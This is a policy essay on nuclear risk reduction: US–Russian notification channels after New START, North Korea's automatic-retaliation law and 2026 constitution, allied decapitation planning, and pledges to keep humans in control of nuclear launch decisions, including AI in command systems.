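Most of the information exchange under New START had ended before the treaty expired. The treaty had provided for up to 18 inspections a year, regular data on each side's forces, and thousands of notices about the movement and status of missiles and bombers. Russia stopped taking part in 2023, and the United States responded by withholding most of its own information.

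The expiry did end a ban on interfering with the satellites each country used to check on the other, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* points out. The 1971 agreement still requires each country to warn the other if signs of interference with early-warning systems create a risk of nuclear war, but it does not forbid the interference.

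| Arrangement | Position in late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Probably available | Neither government has announced closing it |
| 1971 accidents agreement | Apparently in force | It has no expiry date, and neither side has announced leaving |
| Risk reduction centers | Probably operating | Launch notices, which normally pass through them, continue |
| Advance notice of missile launches | Operating | Russia's Foreign Ministry confirmed it in August |
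| Joint warning center | Never opened | |
| New START data and inspections | Ended | Suspended in 2023; treaty expired in 2026 |

The evidence on launch notices is the most direct. Popov (2026) reported for the Russian news site Vesti that in August 2026 the United States and 40 other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice of ballistic missile and space launches. They did so after missile tests in the Pacific that they thought had come with too little warning. Russia's Foreign Ministry called the appeal legally unsound and said Russia already exchanges such notices with the United States, according to the state-funded outlet RT (2026). The ministry was defending itself against criticism, but Washington could easily have exposed the claim if it were false.

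Russia also publishes warnings to pilots before its tests. Podvig (2026), in *Attempted test launch, probably of Avangard, from Dombarovskiy*, inferred from the areas closed to aircraft that a test planned for early September probably involved Avangard, a hypersonic glider, and that Russia had apparently called it off. Such warnings give other governments a second source if an official notice doesn't reach them.

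In November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that a secure line between the American and Russian presidents existed but was not in use at the time. The hotline could still have been working, since most of its traffic has always been test messages.

Russian officials gave mixed signals about resuming arms control talks with the United States in the autumn of 2026. In late September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that negotiations should have started "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp 2026). On October 20, he said that the two countries urgently needed to resume their dialogue, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti (2026). The same day, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said he saw no basis for resuming it. He said the only contacts on arms control were occasional meetings of senior officials at United Nations gatherings and similar events (Vesti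 2026).

A month later Putin, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Ryabkov then said that there were still no grounds to expect formal talks, either with Washington alone or with China as well, but that the leaders' discussions might bring such talks closer (Kommersant, 2026).

Peskov and Ryabkov may not disagree as much as their words suggest, since Moscow can want talks and still withhold them to get something in return. The government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026) reported that Ryabkov had said in June that a full dialogue would require, among other things, a change in American policy toward Russia.

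Launch notices have continued without such talks, which suggests that small practical agreements can survive a bad relationship. *After the New START treaty*, by the Deep Cuts group of arms control experts, proposes extending the American–Russian and Russian–Chinese notice agreements to Britain and France, so that all five countries would notify one another of launches. The Quincy Institute wants Washington and Moscow to resume notices of nuclear exercises and force movements. Ryabkov left a small opening for such work in October. The radio station Govorit Moskva (2026) reported him saying that new contacts were possible at the margins of international meetings while France coordinates the five powers' discussions.

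## North Korea: automatic retaliation, decapitation plans and unanswered calls

The United States and Russia still warn each other before testing long-range missiles. North Korea has no such arrangement with the United States and has not answered South Korea's routine calls since April 2023. But it has announced how it intends to respond if the United States or South Korea attacks its leader or cuts him off from his forces.

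### Three readings of the 2022 law

On September 8, 2022, North Korea's parliament passed a law on nuclear forces, replacing one from 2013. Article 3 gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the weapons. A "state nuclear forces command organization", whose members Kim appoints, assists him from the decision to use a weapon through to its launch. If an enemy attack endangers the command system, the law requires a nuclear strike to be launched "automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance, as Davenport reported in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (2022).

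This clause can apply while Kim is still alive. Bombing a communications bunker could put the command system in danger. Jamming or hacking might also count, since the clause doesn't define "danger".

Lee Sangkyu, a researcher at the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses in Seoul, takes "automatically" almost literally. In *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, he compares the clause to the Soviet Perimeter system and expects North Korea to try to build something similar in the long term. He also notes that North Korea's early warning is weak, which makes his reading harder to accept for now. A system that fired on warning would need far better satellites and radars. One that fired when it lost contact with Pyongyang would be cheaper to build, but a power cut could also break contact. Perimeter probably kept a human crew, so a copy of it would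 make retaliation only semi-automatic.

Other analysts expect people to make the decision. Salma Shaheen of King's College London, in APLN's *North Korea's Nuclear Use Doctrine*, thinks the wording implies pre-delegation, although she sees little sign that Kim likes to share power. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment expected "organizational steps" rather than a technical system. He suggested in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through* that, for example, a senior party official might confirm Kim's death and so release the weapons.

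The third reading is a standing plan. It comes from *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly*, published by 38 North, the Stimson Center's website on North Korea. The article followed a study by the same researchers of five ways North Korea could organize nuclear command. In the "automatic" model, Kim prepares an order in advance, perhaps as a recording. If he fears that an attack is about to remove him, or if one does, officers pass the order to selected launch sites with targets already assigned. Nobody inherits his authority, and the survivors are not supposed to reconsider.

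| Reading | What follows an attack on the command system | Who could still hold fire |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Sensors trigger a launch or send out the launch order | Nobody, or a crew as in Perimeter |
| Pre-delegated officers | Commanders use authority they already have | The commanders |
| Standing plan | Officers transmit an order that Kim prepared | Officers, but only by disobeying |

The standing plan fits the published text best because it explains both the plan decided in advance and the organization that assists Kim throughout. It also suits a leader who, as 38 North's analysts observe, replaces his senior generals unusually often. None of this proves that the arrangement exists or would work in a war. If it does exist, an officer who sees that only the power has failed could still hesitate, but he would have orders to launch and nobody to consult.

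### The 2026 constitution does not contain the clause

In May 2026 several news outlets reported that North Korea had written automatic retaliation into its constitution. RBC-Ukraine's *Pyongyang codifies automatic nuclear strike in case of Kim Jong Un assassination* (2026) attributes the story to The Telegraph, a British newspaper, which cited a briefing by South Korean intelligence.

The story is wrong, because no article in the English text in North Korea Leadership Watch's *DPRK Constitution 2026* provides for an automatic strike. Article 56 calls North Korea a "responsible nuclear-weapon state". Article 89 gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and allows him to delegate authority over their use to a state nuclear command body. The 2023 version put him in command of all the armed forces without mentioning nuclear weapons separately, according to a comparison in the Institute for the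 Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026).

Reporters seem to have conflated North Korea's constitution with its nuclear policy law. Bulin's headline, *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, places the clause in the constitution, but his article quotes it from the law. The News' *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* also quotes Article 3 of the law, then a professor who says the constitution now includes the policy. Two South Korean lawmakers described the intelligence briefing to reporters, and their account in The Asia Business Daily's *NIS* mentions Kim's authority over nuclear weapons but not an automatic strike. North Korea posted the constitution online in November. The text confirmed the changes already reported, according to Reddy (2026) in *North Korea posts text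 of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*.

Analysts disagree about how much Article 89 changes. The Institute for the Study of War calls it North Korea's first mention of delegating nuclear command, and suggests that Kim wants scattered launchers to be able to fire after losing contact with Pyongyang. According to 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), the article very probably just publicizes wartime plans that have existed for years.

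On either view, Article 89 points toward delegation, which is a substitute for automation. But the article provides only that Kim "may" delegate, and nothing obliges him to do so before a crisis. If he died without delegating, his forces would have to rely on the 2022 clause and whatever plan exists to carry it out.

### South Korea's three-part plan

South Korea has no nuclear weapons. It plans to meet a North Korean nuclear attack with conventional forces in three ways:

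- Kill Chain is the plan for preemption. If an attack appears imminent, South Korea would strike the North's missiles and possibly its senior leaders.
- Korea Air and Missile Defense would intercept missiles that the North had already launched.
- Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation would strike the North's leaders and main military facilities in response to an attack.

The line between preemption and retaliation has not always been clear. In September 2016 a South Korean military source told the news agency Yonhap about plans to retaliate before any nuclear attack had happened. Missiles would destroy the parts of Pyongyang where leaders might be hiding as soon as the North showed signs of using a nuclear weapon.

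During the tensions of 2017, the first Trump administration denied that it intended to launch a limited "bloody nose" strike. But The Business Standard, citing a book by the journalist Bob Woodward, reports that the administration privately reviewed and updated war plans for decapitation. Davenport notes that American and South Korean forces had also simulated decapitation strikes in joint exercises.

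| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2012 | South Korea starts developing Kill Chain as the North's nuclear program grows |
| April 2013 | North Korea passes its first law on nuclear weapons |
| 2016 | South Korea adds retaliation against the leadership |
| 2017 | The United States updates its decapitation plans, by Woodward's account |
| 2018 | The allies suspend major exercises, and the two Koreas sign a military agreement |
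| May 2022 | Yoon Suk-yeol becomes South Korea's president and puts new emphasis on Kill Chain |
| September 2022 | North Korea passes the law with the "automatic" clause |
| March 2026 | North Korea's parliament revises the constitution |

The order of events is consistent with decapitation plans having led to the clause, and Kim named Kill Chain in his speech on the new law. But Kill Chain was ten years old by then, and South Korea had developed it in response to the North's weapons. In 19FortyFive's *North Korea Showcases to the World Its Dangerous Nuclear Weapons Strategy*, Panda treats the law as part of a nuclear force maturing, something like the policy reviews that American governments publish. Allied plans probably explain the clause better than they explain why North Korea wanted a new law or a larger arsenal.

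Andrei Lankov, a historian at Kookmin University in Seoul, told The News that the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's leaders in February 2026 were "the wake-up call" for Pyongyang. But 38 North's view is that the delegation plans are years old, which suggests that the strikes added urgency to an existing policy.

Both Koreas now have plans to strike first. Under the 2022 law, North Korea could use nuclear weapons if it judged an attack on important strategic targets to be "on the horizon". South Korea's Kill Chain plan depends on a similar judgment. In a crisis, either side's preparations to strike first could look to the other like the attack it plans to preempt.

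### What a promise to spare Kim would contain

American officials have often told North Korea that they mean it no harm. In 2005, during six-nation talks, the United States affirmed that it had no intention of attacking or invading the country with nuclear or conventional weapons. After the 2022 law, the White House repeated that it had no hostile intent, as quoted in *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes*. These statements describe peacetime intentions, whereas a promise to renounce decapitation would have to cover a crisis and at least part of a war.

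Both the American and South Korean presidents would have to make it, because South Korea could kill Kim with its own missiles. Japan is also acquiring missiles that can reach North Korea, so its signature would help.

The two governments could promise not to attack North Korea's head of state, his successors, or the people and communications that connect them to the nuclear forces. The promise should include successors because a leader who has named one may feel less need for a standing order. It should also cover jamming and hacking as well as bombing.

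The hardest part to draft is the exception. The allies could choose among four versions:

- **No exception.** This would reassure Kim most, but he could use nuclear weapons and still be personally safe. It would also reverse American policy. The Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 warned that no North Korean regime could use nuclear weapons and survive.
- **An exception after nuclear use.** The allies could still threaten Kim's life to deter a nuclear attack, and South Korea could keep most of its retaliation plan.
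- **An exception after any armed attack.** This would preserve the threat against a conventional invasion, but a border clash could cancel the promise just when Kim most needed to believe it.
- **An exception when a nuclear attack seems imminent.** Kill Chain could stay as it is, and the promise would be nearly worthless, because Kim could never know what analysts in Seoul considered imminent.

The best compromise is a promise not to attack North Korea's leaders unless it uses nuclear weapons. South Korea could keep its plans for preemptive strikes on missiles but would have to drop leaders from the Kill Chain target list. However, the promise would lapse even if North Korea only exploded one weapon over the sea as a warning and still had nearly all its arsenal. Killing Kim then might remove the only person who could order his forces to stop, so the exception should allow the allies to attack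 him but not commit them to it.

Some military changes would make the promise more credible. The allies could stop rehearsing raids and air strikes on leadership sites while still practicing the defense of South Korea. In December 2017, Seoul created a special forces brigade of about 1,000 soldiers to go after the North's leaders in a war. Seoul could retrain the brigade to secure nuclear weapons if the regime collapsed, but disbanding it would be clearer, because the two missions require such similar skills that Pyongyang might not notice much difference.

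South Korea's missiles would be harder to deal with. In 2024 Seoul unveiled the Hyunmoo-5, which carries a warhead of roughly eight tons and could hit deeply buried command posts. Seoul would want to keep the missile for retaliation under an exception for nuclear use. Seoul could base the launchers farther south and announce that they would stay in garrison during exercises. These steps would give North Korea only a little more warning, because a ballistic missile crosses the peninsula in minutes.

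### Why Pyongyang might not believe it

Kim has reason to discount promises about his safety. The Business Standard notes that Washington and Seoul say they do not seek to change his government by force, yet both have war plans that imply strikes on its leaders. The 2017 denials seem no more credible now that Woodward has described the planning behind them. Kim also knows from the killing of Iran's supreme leader that a state can find and kill a well-guarded leader if it is willing to accept the consequences.

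The promise might also not last, because South Korean presidents serve a single five-year term and their policies toward the North differ sharply. Yoon spent heavily on the weapons for Kill Chain, while Lee Jae Myung, who took office in 2025, has switched to conciliation. A law passed by both legislatures would be harder to reverse than a statement by two presidents, though a future president could still disregard it in a war.

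Kim would notice if the allies held no decapitation drills for three years, because South Korean officials and newspapers discuss these exercises openly, but he could not see whether his bunkers were still on a target list. In Kydd's terms, canceling a few drills is a weak signal, and disbanding a trained brigade is a stronger one.

In *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026), Oxford scholar Edward Howell says the revised text lets Pyongyang present South Korea as the aggressor, because only the South's constitution still aims at reunification. A regime that finds this portrayal useful at home may prefer to keep the threat and reject the promise. Even then, Kim's generals would hear about the canceled drills, and allied forces would be less prepared to kill him on short notice.

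### Does the threat restrain Kim?

Enormous losses among his people may not deter a dictator who expects to survive in a bunker, but a threat to the bunker could. This is a good reason for South Korea, which has no nuclear weapons, to aim precise missiles at Kim, since it can make that threat without relying on Washington. The Institute for the Study of War adds that Kim might attempt more provocations if he came to believe that his nuclear forces could survive a decapitation strike.

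It is hard to tell how much this threat has achieved, because Kim also faces American nuclear weapons and did not start a war in his first four years in power, before South Korea added its plan to retaliate against him.

The evidence that the threat encourages faster launch is more direct, though it consists mostly of texts. North Korea passed a law that responds to this threat, and Kim Jong Un named Kill Chain when he explained it. According to 38 North's 2022 analysis, Kim might use his weapons early rather than lose them if he doubted that a standing order would get through after his death. He might also hand over control too soon because he feared being killed, and then be unable to manage a crisis he could have survived. Shaheen points out that North Korea has little ability to detect a small cruise missile attack. Kim therefore can't count on any warning and has to make his arrangements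 for retaliation in advance.

Threatening to kill Kim after he uses nuclear weapons gives him a reason not to use them, but threatening to kill him before then gives him a reason to arrange a launch that doesn't depend on him. Limiting the threat to nuclear use therefore keeps much of what its supporters want, though the threat would no longer cover a conventional invasion by the North or an imminent nuclear attack.

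### What Seoul would lose

In a conventional war, the promise would protect Kim while he directed the invasion. North Korean artillery can reach Seoul, and killing Kim might end the shelling sooner than destroying the guns one by one. South Korea could still attack the army's field headquarters if they were separate from the nuclear command, but they may not be, because one person commands everything. North Korea would also have an incentive to put nuclear communications in every important headquarters so that the promise covered them all. The allies could limit the promise to a published list of sites and refuse to add new ones.

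The loss is more complicated when a nuclear attack seems imminent. Suppose the allies think there is a chance p that Kim will launch if they leave him alone, and a chance s that killing him would prevent a launch. Attacking him makes a launch less likely only if

1 − s < p

If killing Kim would prevent a launch 80% of the time, an attack reduces the danger once the allies think there is more than a 20% chance that he will fire. If a standing plan to retaliate lowers that success rate to 30%, they would have to think the chance that he will fire is more than 70%. These figures are invented, and they leave out any missiles that the allies destroy in the same attack. But they illustrate why Kim would publish such a clause, which gives him some protection even if the allies only think it might be real.

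Decapitation is therefore becoming less useful to Seoul as a way to stop a nuclear attack. Every step Kim takes to let others fire without him lowers s, and Article 89 may be such a step. If South Korea gave up decapitation, it would be giving up an option that works best against a command system Pyongyang is trying to replace.

South Korea would also lose some confidence. Han describes North Korean exercises that simulate nuclear strikes on South Korean ports, airbases and command centers. If Seoul promised to spare the North's leaders while the North practiced attacking South Korea's, it might look weak to many voters, and some would see another reason for South Korea to build nuclear weapons. The allies could ask the North to promise in return not to attack South Korea's leaders or command centers. Pyongyang would probably refuse, but the request would make the offer easier to defend in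 Seoul.

### What earlier reassurance achieved

Pauses in exercises have sometimes coincided with better North Korean behavior. In January 1992 the United States and South Korea called off that year's Team Spirit, their largest joint exercise, and North Korea agreed to admit international nuclear inspectors. In March 1993, days after the exercise resumed, North Korea announced it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A dispute over what the inspectors could see was at least as important, so the exercise was only part of the reason for either decision.

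Donald Trump ordered a second pause in joint exercises after meeting Kim in Singapore in June 2018. The allies canceled their large summer exercise and replaced the next spring's exercises with smaller ones. North Korea launched no intercontinental missiles between November 2017 and early 2022, but Kim had declared a halt to these tests in April 2018, two months before the pause, so the pause at most helped to prolong the halt.

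It did not slow Kim's nuclear program much. North Korean engineers kept working on the next generation of weapons throughout the diplomacy, Panda writes. Short-range missile tests resumed in May 2019, after a summit in Hanoi failed over sanctions and dismantlement. That August, Kim complained to Trump in a letter that the exercises were continuing, apparently objecting even to smaller ones. The allies resumed large field exercises in August 2022, a few weeks before the new law, although North Korea had probably started drafting the law before the exercises resumed.

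The two Koreas' military agreement of September 2018 was more concrete. It created no-fly zones along the border and banned artillery practice and large maneuvers within five kilometers of it. Each side withdrew from 11 guard posts in the demilitarized zone, and soldiers crossed over to inspect the other side's work. By South Korea's count, the North clearly violated the agreement 17 times by the end of 2022, nearly all of them in that year. The agreement therefore held fairly well for about four years, and both sides could see whether it was working.

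The inter-Korean military agreement collapsed within days in November 2023. North Korea launched a spy satellite, and South Korea responded by suspending the agreement's no-fly zones. The next day, the North renounced the whole agreement and sent armed soldiers back to its guard posts. Seoul suspended what was left in June 2024. The agreement had reduced the chance of a border clash that might have led to war, but it didn't address decapitation, so it probably did little to reduce Kim's fear for his life.

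Lee has tried to revive some of it. The Institute for the Study of War reports that he removed propaganda loudspeakers from the border, withdrew troops from guard posts and suggested restoring a no-fly zone. North Korea has accepted none of this. In February 2026 Kim told a party congress that the North had "absolutely no business dealing with South Korea", according to Cole, and in May he ordered his commanders to militarize the border further. But Lee has not given up the weapons Kim fears. A South Korean military spokesman described a North Korean missile test in October as a protest against the South's successful launch of a hypersonic glide vehicle.

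In one milder sign, North Korea's new constitution treats the South as a separate state but uses no hostile language specifically about it, South Korean intelligence told lawmakers.

### Calls that nobody answers

North and South Korea first connected a telephone line in 1971. Officials at liaison and military offices made daily test calls, as staff at the American and Russian risk reduction centers do, until the North stopped answering in April 2023. The North had also cut the lines in June 2020 and restored them 13 months later, so the silence may not be permanent. While it lasts, South Korea can't quickly explain a stray drone or an accidental shot to the North.

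North Korea still communicates by telephone when it chooses to. In October 2024 its army said it had called the American military to explain that it was about to fortify the border and wanted to avoid a misunderstanding. The call went to the Americans rather than to Seoul, which suggests that the allies could route urgent messages through the US-led United Nations Command at the border, even if this offends South Korean pride.

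Such a line would do more to reduce the danger of the 2022 clause if it reached the people who would carry out the standing plan, because they are the ones who might mistake a power failure in Pyongyang for a decapitation strike. Both the law and the constitution refer to a nuclear command body, so the allies at least know which office to ask for. But Kim might worry that anyone who could talk to his nuclear commanders could also bribe or deceive them.

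Trump has had little more success than Lee. He tried the existing phone lines and got no response, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump’s efforts to contact Kim Jong Un are met with silence* (2026), which retells a Wall Street Journal report. White House officials then had people wait outside North Korea's mission to the United Nations in New York and press a letter into a passing diplomat's hands. The diplomat later tossed it, unopened, in front of an American representative at a UN meeting. Press TV, an Iranian state outlet, dates the calls to 2025 in its version of the same story, *Kim Jong Un ignores Trump's ‘outreach’ amid Washington’s refusal* (2026).

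Washington tried again in 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Will Donald Trump be able to get North Korea back* reported that Washington had received no reply from Pyongyang before the November summit in China, where the two leaders might have met. The Journal's sources said both sides then made a last-minute effort to arrange talks, which failed because Kim set conditions that Washington would not accept. A Trump administration official denied that anyone had tried to arrange a meeting. If the Journal's sources are right, Kim conveyed his conditions to Washington through some channel.

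### Would Washington stop demanding denuclearization?

The Wall Street Journal's report of November 22, 2026, is the original source for the claim that Washington may soften its demand. As The New Voice of Ukraine relays it, one person familiar with the matter said that officials had discussed four ideas for drawing Kim into a meeting:

- a formal end to the Korean War, which stopped with an armistice in 1953
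- a statement that would not demand the dismantling of North Korea's nuclear program, but would also stop short of recognizing the country as a nuclear power
- limits on nuclear weapons and missile testing
- liaison offices, a step toward full diplomatic relations

This is thin evidence for a change of policy, because it comes from one unnamed person describing ideas under discussion, and the United States has not publicly adopted them. The idea is still plausible. Victor Cha, a former American official who worked on North Korea, expects Trump to seek a deal to end the war as part of his legacy. Cha told O'Connor (2026), in *Why Trump should still talk to North Korea*, that it was "a very open question" whether a deal would lead to denuclearization.

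Kim is asking for more. Press TV reports that in a February speech he offered peaceful coexistence if the United States accepted his nuclear program, and "eternal confrontation" if it did not. A statement that left out dismantlement might not satisfy him, but it would come much closer to his terms than the American position in Hanoi did.

Trump and Kim exchanged at least 27 letters in 2018 and 2019. On November 24, Trump hinted that he might start writing to Kim again, according to The Korea Daily's *Trump Kim Jong Un letters* (2026). Within two days, Kim had visited plants that produce nuclear material and called for more weapons, as the Associated Press reported in PBS News' *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026).

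None of the four reported ideas would stop the allies from planning to kill Kim. A peace treaty might make war seem less likely to him. Limits on missile tests could make him more dependent on firing quickly, by slowing his work on missiles that are easier to hide. Liaison offices are the most useful of the four for preventing a mistaken launch, because each capital would have someone from the other side who could answer questions. A promise not to attack Kim or his communications would require Washington to concede less on sanctions or recognition than most of what he has asked for, but there is no sign in the reporting that anyone has offered one.

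## Pledges to keep humans in nuclear launch decisions

Every nuclear state would make the same promise under a human-control pledge, whereas most of the options so far would have the United States and its allies change their own weapons or war plans. Rivals can agree on such a pledge even when they agree on little else, because it doesn't require them to take any weapons out of service. The United States, Britain, France and China have made such pledges, but Russia and North Korea apparently have not.

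### What the pledges cover

In a 2022 UN working paper, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep "human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. Taken literally, that promise covers the analysts who judge a warning and the crews who fire. But Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the working paper does not mention AI. Shanahan adds that the State Department put nearly the same clause into a draft declaration on military AI but left it out of the final version.

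Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower pledge when they met in Lima in November 2024. They affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The pledge does not cover how an attack is detected or how weapons are fired once the decision is made.

UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has the widest scope. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, whether or not those systems use AI. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies under which systems containing AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution is not legally binding.

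| | Who agreed | What people must control | Does it mention AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper, 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Actions critical to informing or executing the decision | No |
| Biden–Xi, 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes, as the context |
| UN resolution, 2025 | 118 states, none with nuclear weapons | Nuclear command systems as a whole | Yes |

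None of these texts specifies when the human decision must happen. A leader could switch on an automated launch system in a crisis and claim that switching it on was the decision. The Biden–Xi wording leaves room for that claim. The 2022 wording makes the claim harder to defend, because no person would control the firing. Both wordings would probably permit launch on warning and a system like Perimeter, whose crew can reportedly decline to fire.

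The definition of AI creates another gap. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) defines AI in nuclear command as systems trained on large datasets, not rules-based ones. Under that definition, a state could publish the policy the Assembly wants and still build an automated launch system from seismic sensors and conventional code. The state would violate only the Assembly's more general demand for human control.

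A tighter pledge might say that no nuclear weapon will be launched unless a person who is free to refuse decides to launch it after seeing evidence of an attack. This would rule out launch by any machine, however simple. It would also rule out a standing order like the one North Korea may have, and possibly Britain's letters of last resort, depending on their instructions to submarine captains. Britain might therefore resist the wording as much as North Korea would.

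Shanahan worries most about the information that reaches the leader. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and many ordinary sensors and intelligence networks feed into them. AI in one of those networks could affect how a president understands an attack without the president knowing. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping it subordinate to people. The Biden–Xi pledge would still allow a president to make a launch decision in five minutes based on an AI-written summary.

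### The UN vote

The General Assembly adopted the resolution on December 1, 2025, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. A United Nations account of the meeting lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear state voted in favor.

Mennesson and Harjani summarize the objections to the resolution. Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly took it up. The United States, Britain and France complained that the resolution left out the potential benefits of AI in nuclear command, and China abstained for similar reasons. Pakistan said that the resolution did not address risks outside command systems, or differences in how nuclear states run those systems and how much they disclose.

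The Western complaint has some basis. The resolution mentions AI's possible uses in verifying disarmament but none in command systems, where it could help keep communications working after an attack. But the text does not forbid such uses, and all three governments had already promised human control in broad terms. They may have objected more to the forum than to the principle. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes an American warning about a "global governance regime" for AI. The American delegation gave this warning when explaining its vote against a separate, more general resolution on military AI, but the same suspicion may have influenced both votes.

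Russia objected to the venue and the timing, so it could still agree to a pledge negotiated among the nuclear powers. The resolution cites the American–Chinese and Franco-British pledges but none by Russia. Russia's published nuclear policy reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president, but a president could still decide to activate an automated launch system.

North Korea is further from pledging to keep humans in control. Its 2022 law provides for an "automatic" nuclear strike, which is close to the opposite of such a pledge even if officers would carry out the strike.

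### Shenzhen, November 2026

On November 11, a week before an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, the South China Morning Post cited unnamed sources in reporting that China, Russia and the United States were discussing limits on AI in their nuclear arsenals. The other reports cited here rely on those sources for their accounts of the AI talks. According to the Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026), the newspaper said negotiators had largely set aside Ukraine and the denuclearization of Korea to focus on subjects where they might agree. One source told the newspaper that the main one was AI's role in nuclear command, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026). The negotiators also discussed a joint statement against nuclear war. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said Russia was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament but China opposed having it on the agenda,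 the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported.

Xi, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met on November 19 and issued a declaration that included the statement against nuclear war but did not mention AI or nuclear command. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text, which has four short points. The first three concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum, and the immunity of state officials from international courts. In the fourth, the presidents reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

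The declaration also does not say when the dialogue will start. In their Reuters report *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) write that Putin conceded afterwards that the document set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it. Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) traces the declaration's line about nuclear war to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985, and notes that five nuclear powers had repeated it in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. More hopefully, the same article reports that in a statement released before the meeting, Xi did not repeat China's usual position that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China will negotiate.

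The next day, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in a separate meeting that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The Reuters account of the interview, carried by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), also quotes him as saying that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

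This understanding covers far more than nuclear strikes, which surely count as major military operations. It is vaguer than the Biden–Xi pledge, though, because someone who switches on an automated launch system is "involved" in what follows. Bessent also spoke of decisions that the AI makes, which is an odd way to describe human control. He was speaking from memory on television, so his exact words may not matter much, but there is little other evidence of what was agreed. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) reported on November 21 that neither government had released a text.

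Russia was not part of that understanding. On November 20, Ryabkov played down the prospect of talks, saying only that the three-way summit might become "a certain starting point", according to RIA Novosti. Kommersant reported that he also called it rash to reduce security to nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of weapons were appearing. Reporters had asked him about nuclear arms control, so he was not refusing a pledge on AI. But his remarks suggest that Moscow will want any talks to cover more than the subjects Washington finds easiest.

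### The case that pledges are empty

Skeptics argue that leaders give up nothing by pledging to keep humans in control, because no leader would hand the launch decision to a machine anyway. In Kydd's terms, an opponent learns nothing from the pledge, since a hostile government would make the same promise as a benign one. Authoritarian leaders guard this power most jealously, so they might seem to give up the least by pledging.

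The argument applies to a leader who expects to be alive to make the decision, but one who fears a decapitation strike is planning for what happens after his death. The Soviet engineers who proposed an automatic trigger had that case in mind. For a state in that position, a pledge would rule out an option it had seriously considered.

The UN vote is also evidence against the claim that pledges have no downside for the states that make them. If that were true of any promise of human control, however worded, the nuclear states could have voted for the resolution and won approval for doing so. Their votes suggest that they see a downside in broad wording, or in letting the Assembly write it, and that only the narrow version has almost none.

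Defenders of pledges say that they establish a norm and open the way to talks on harder matters. The evidence that they lead to talks is discouraging so far. China and the United States last held an arms control meeting in November 2023, a year before Biden and Xi made their pledge. In the two years after the pledge, their officials seem to have held only quiet conversations about alleged Chinese nuclear tests. The negotiations before Shenzhen support the defenders better, if the reports are accurate, because three hostile governments found in AI a nuclear subject they could discuss.

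A norm against automated launch could matter most inside a government. Building such a system takes years, and it requires money and the work of engineers and generals who may disagree. An officer who opposed the system could point out that the president had publicly promised not to build it. Marshal Akhromeev rejected an automatic trigger for Soviet nuclear weapons without such a promise to cite, but a future chief of staff might need one.

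Pledges may also calm opponents a little. Shanahan warns that simply believing a state is reducing human oversight of its nuclear forces could be destabilizing. A state that thinks its enemy's missiles could launch by themselves has a reason to prepare its own to launch faster. If both sides have kept people in charge, saying so might prevent a pointless race, as long as each believes the other.

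### Checking a promise about software

Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot show whether a launch computer needs human input. To verify human control, inspectors would have to establish that every route from the sensors to the missiles requires a human act. A state could show them one program and run another, and secrecy makes it as hard to prove that a state has not automated launch as to prove that it has.

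Verification is harder still if automatic launch can be switched on and off. Perimeter was reportedly meant to stay off until a crisis, so even an honest inspection before then would have found people in charge. A state could also keep an automatic mode in reserve and load it within hours once war looked likely, which is when the pledge would matter.

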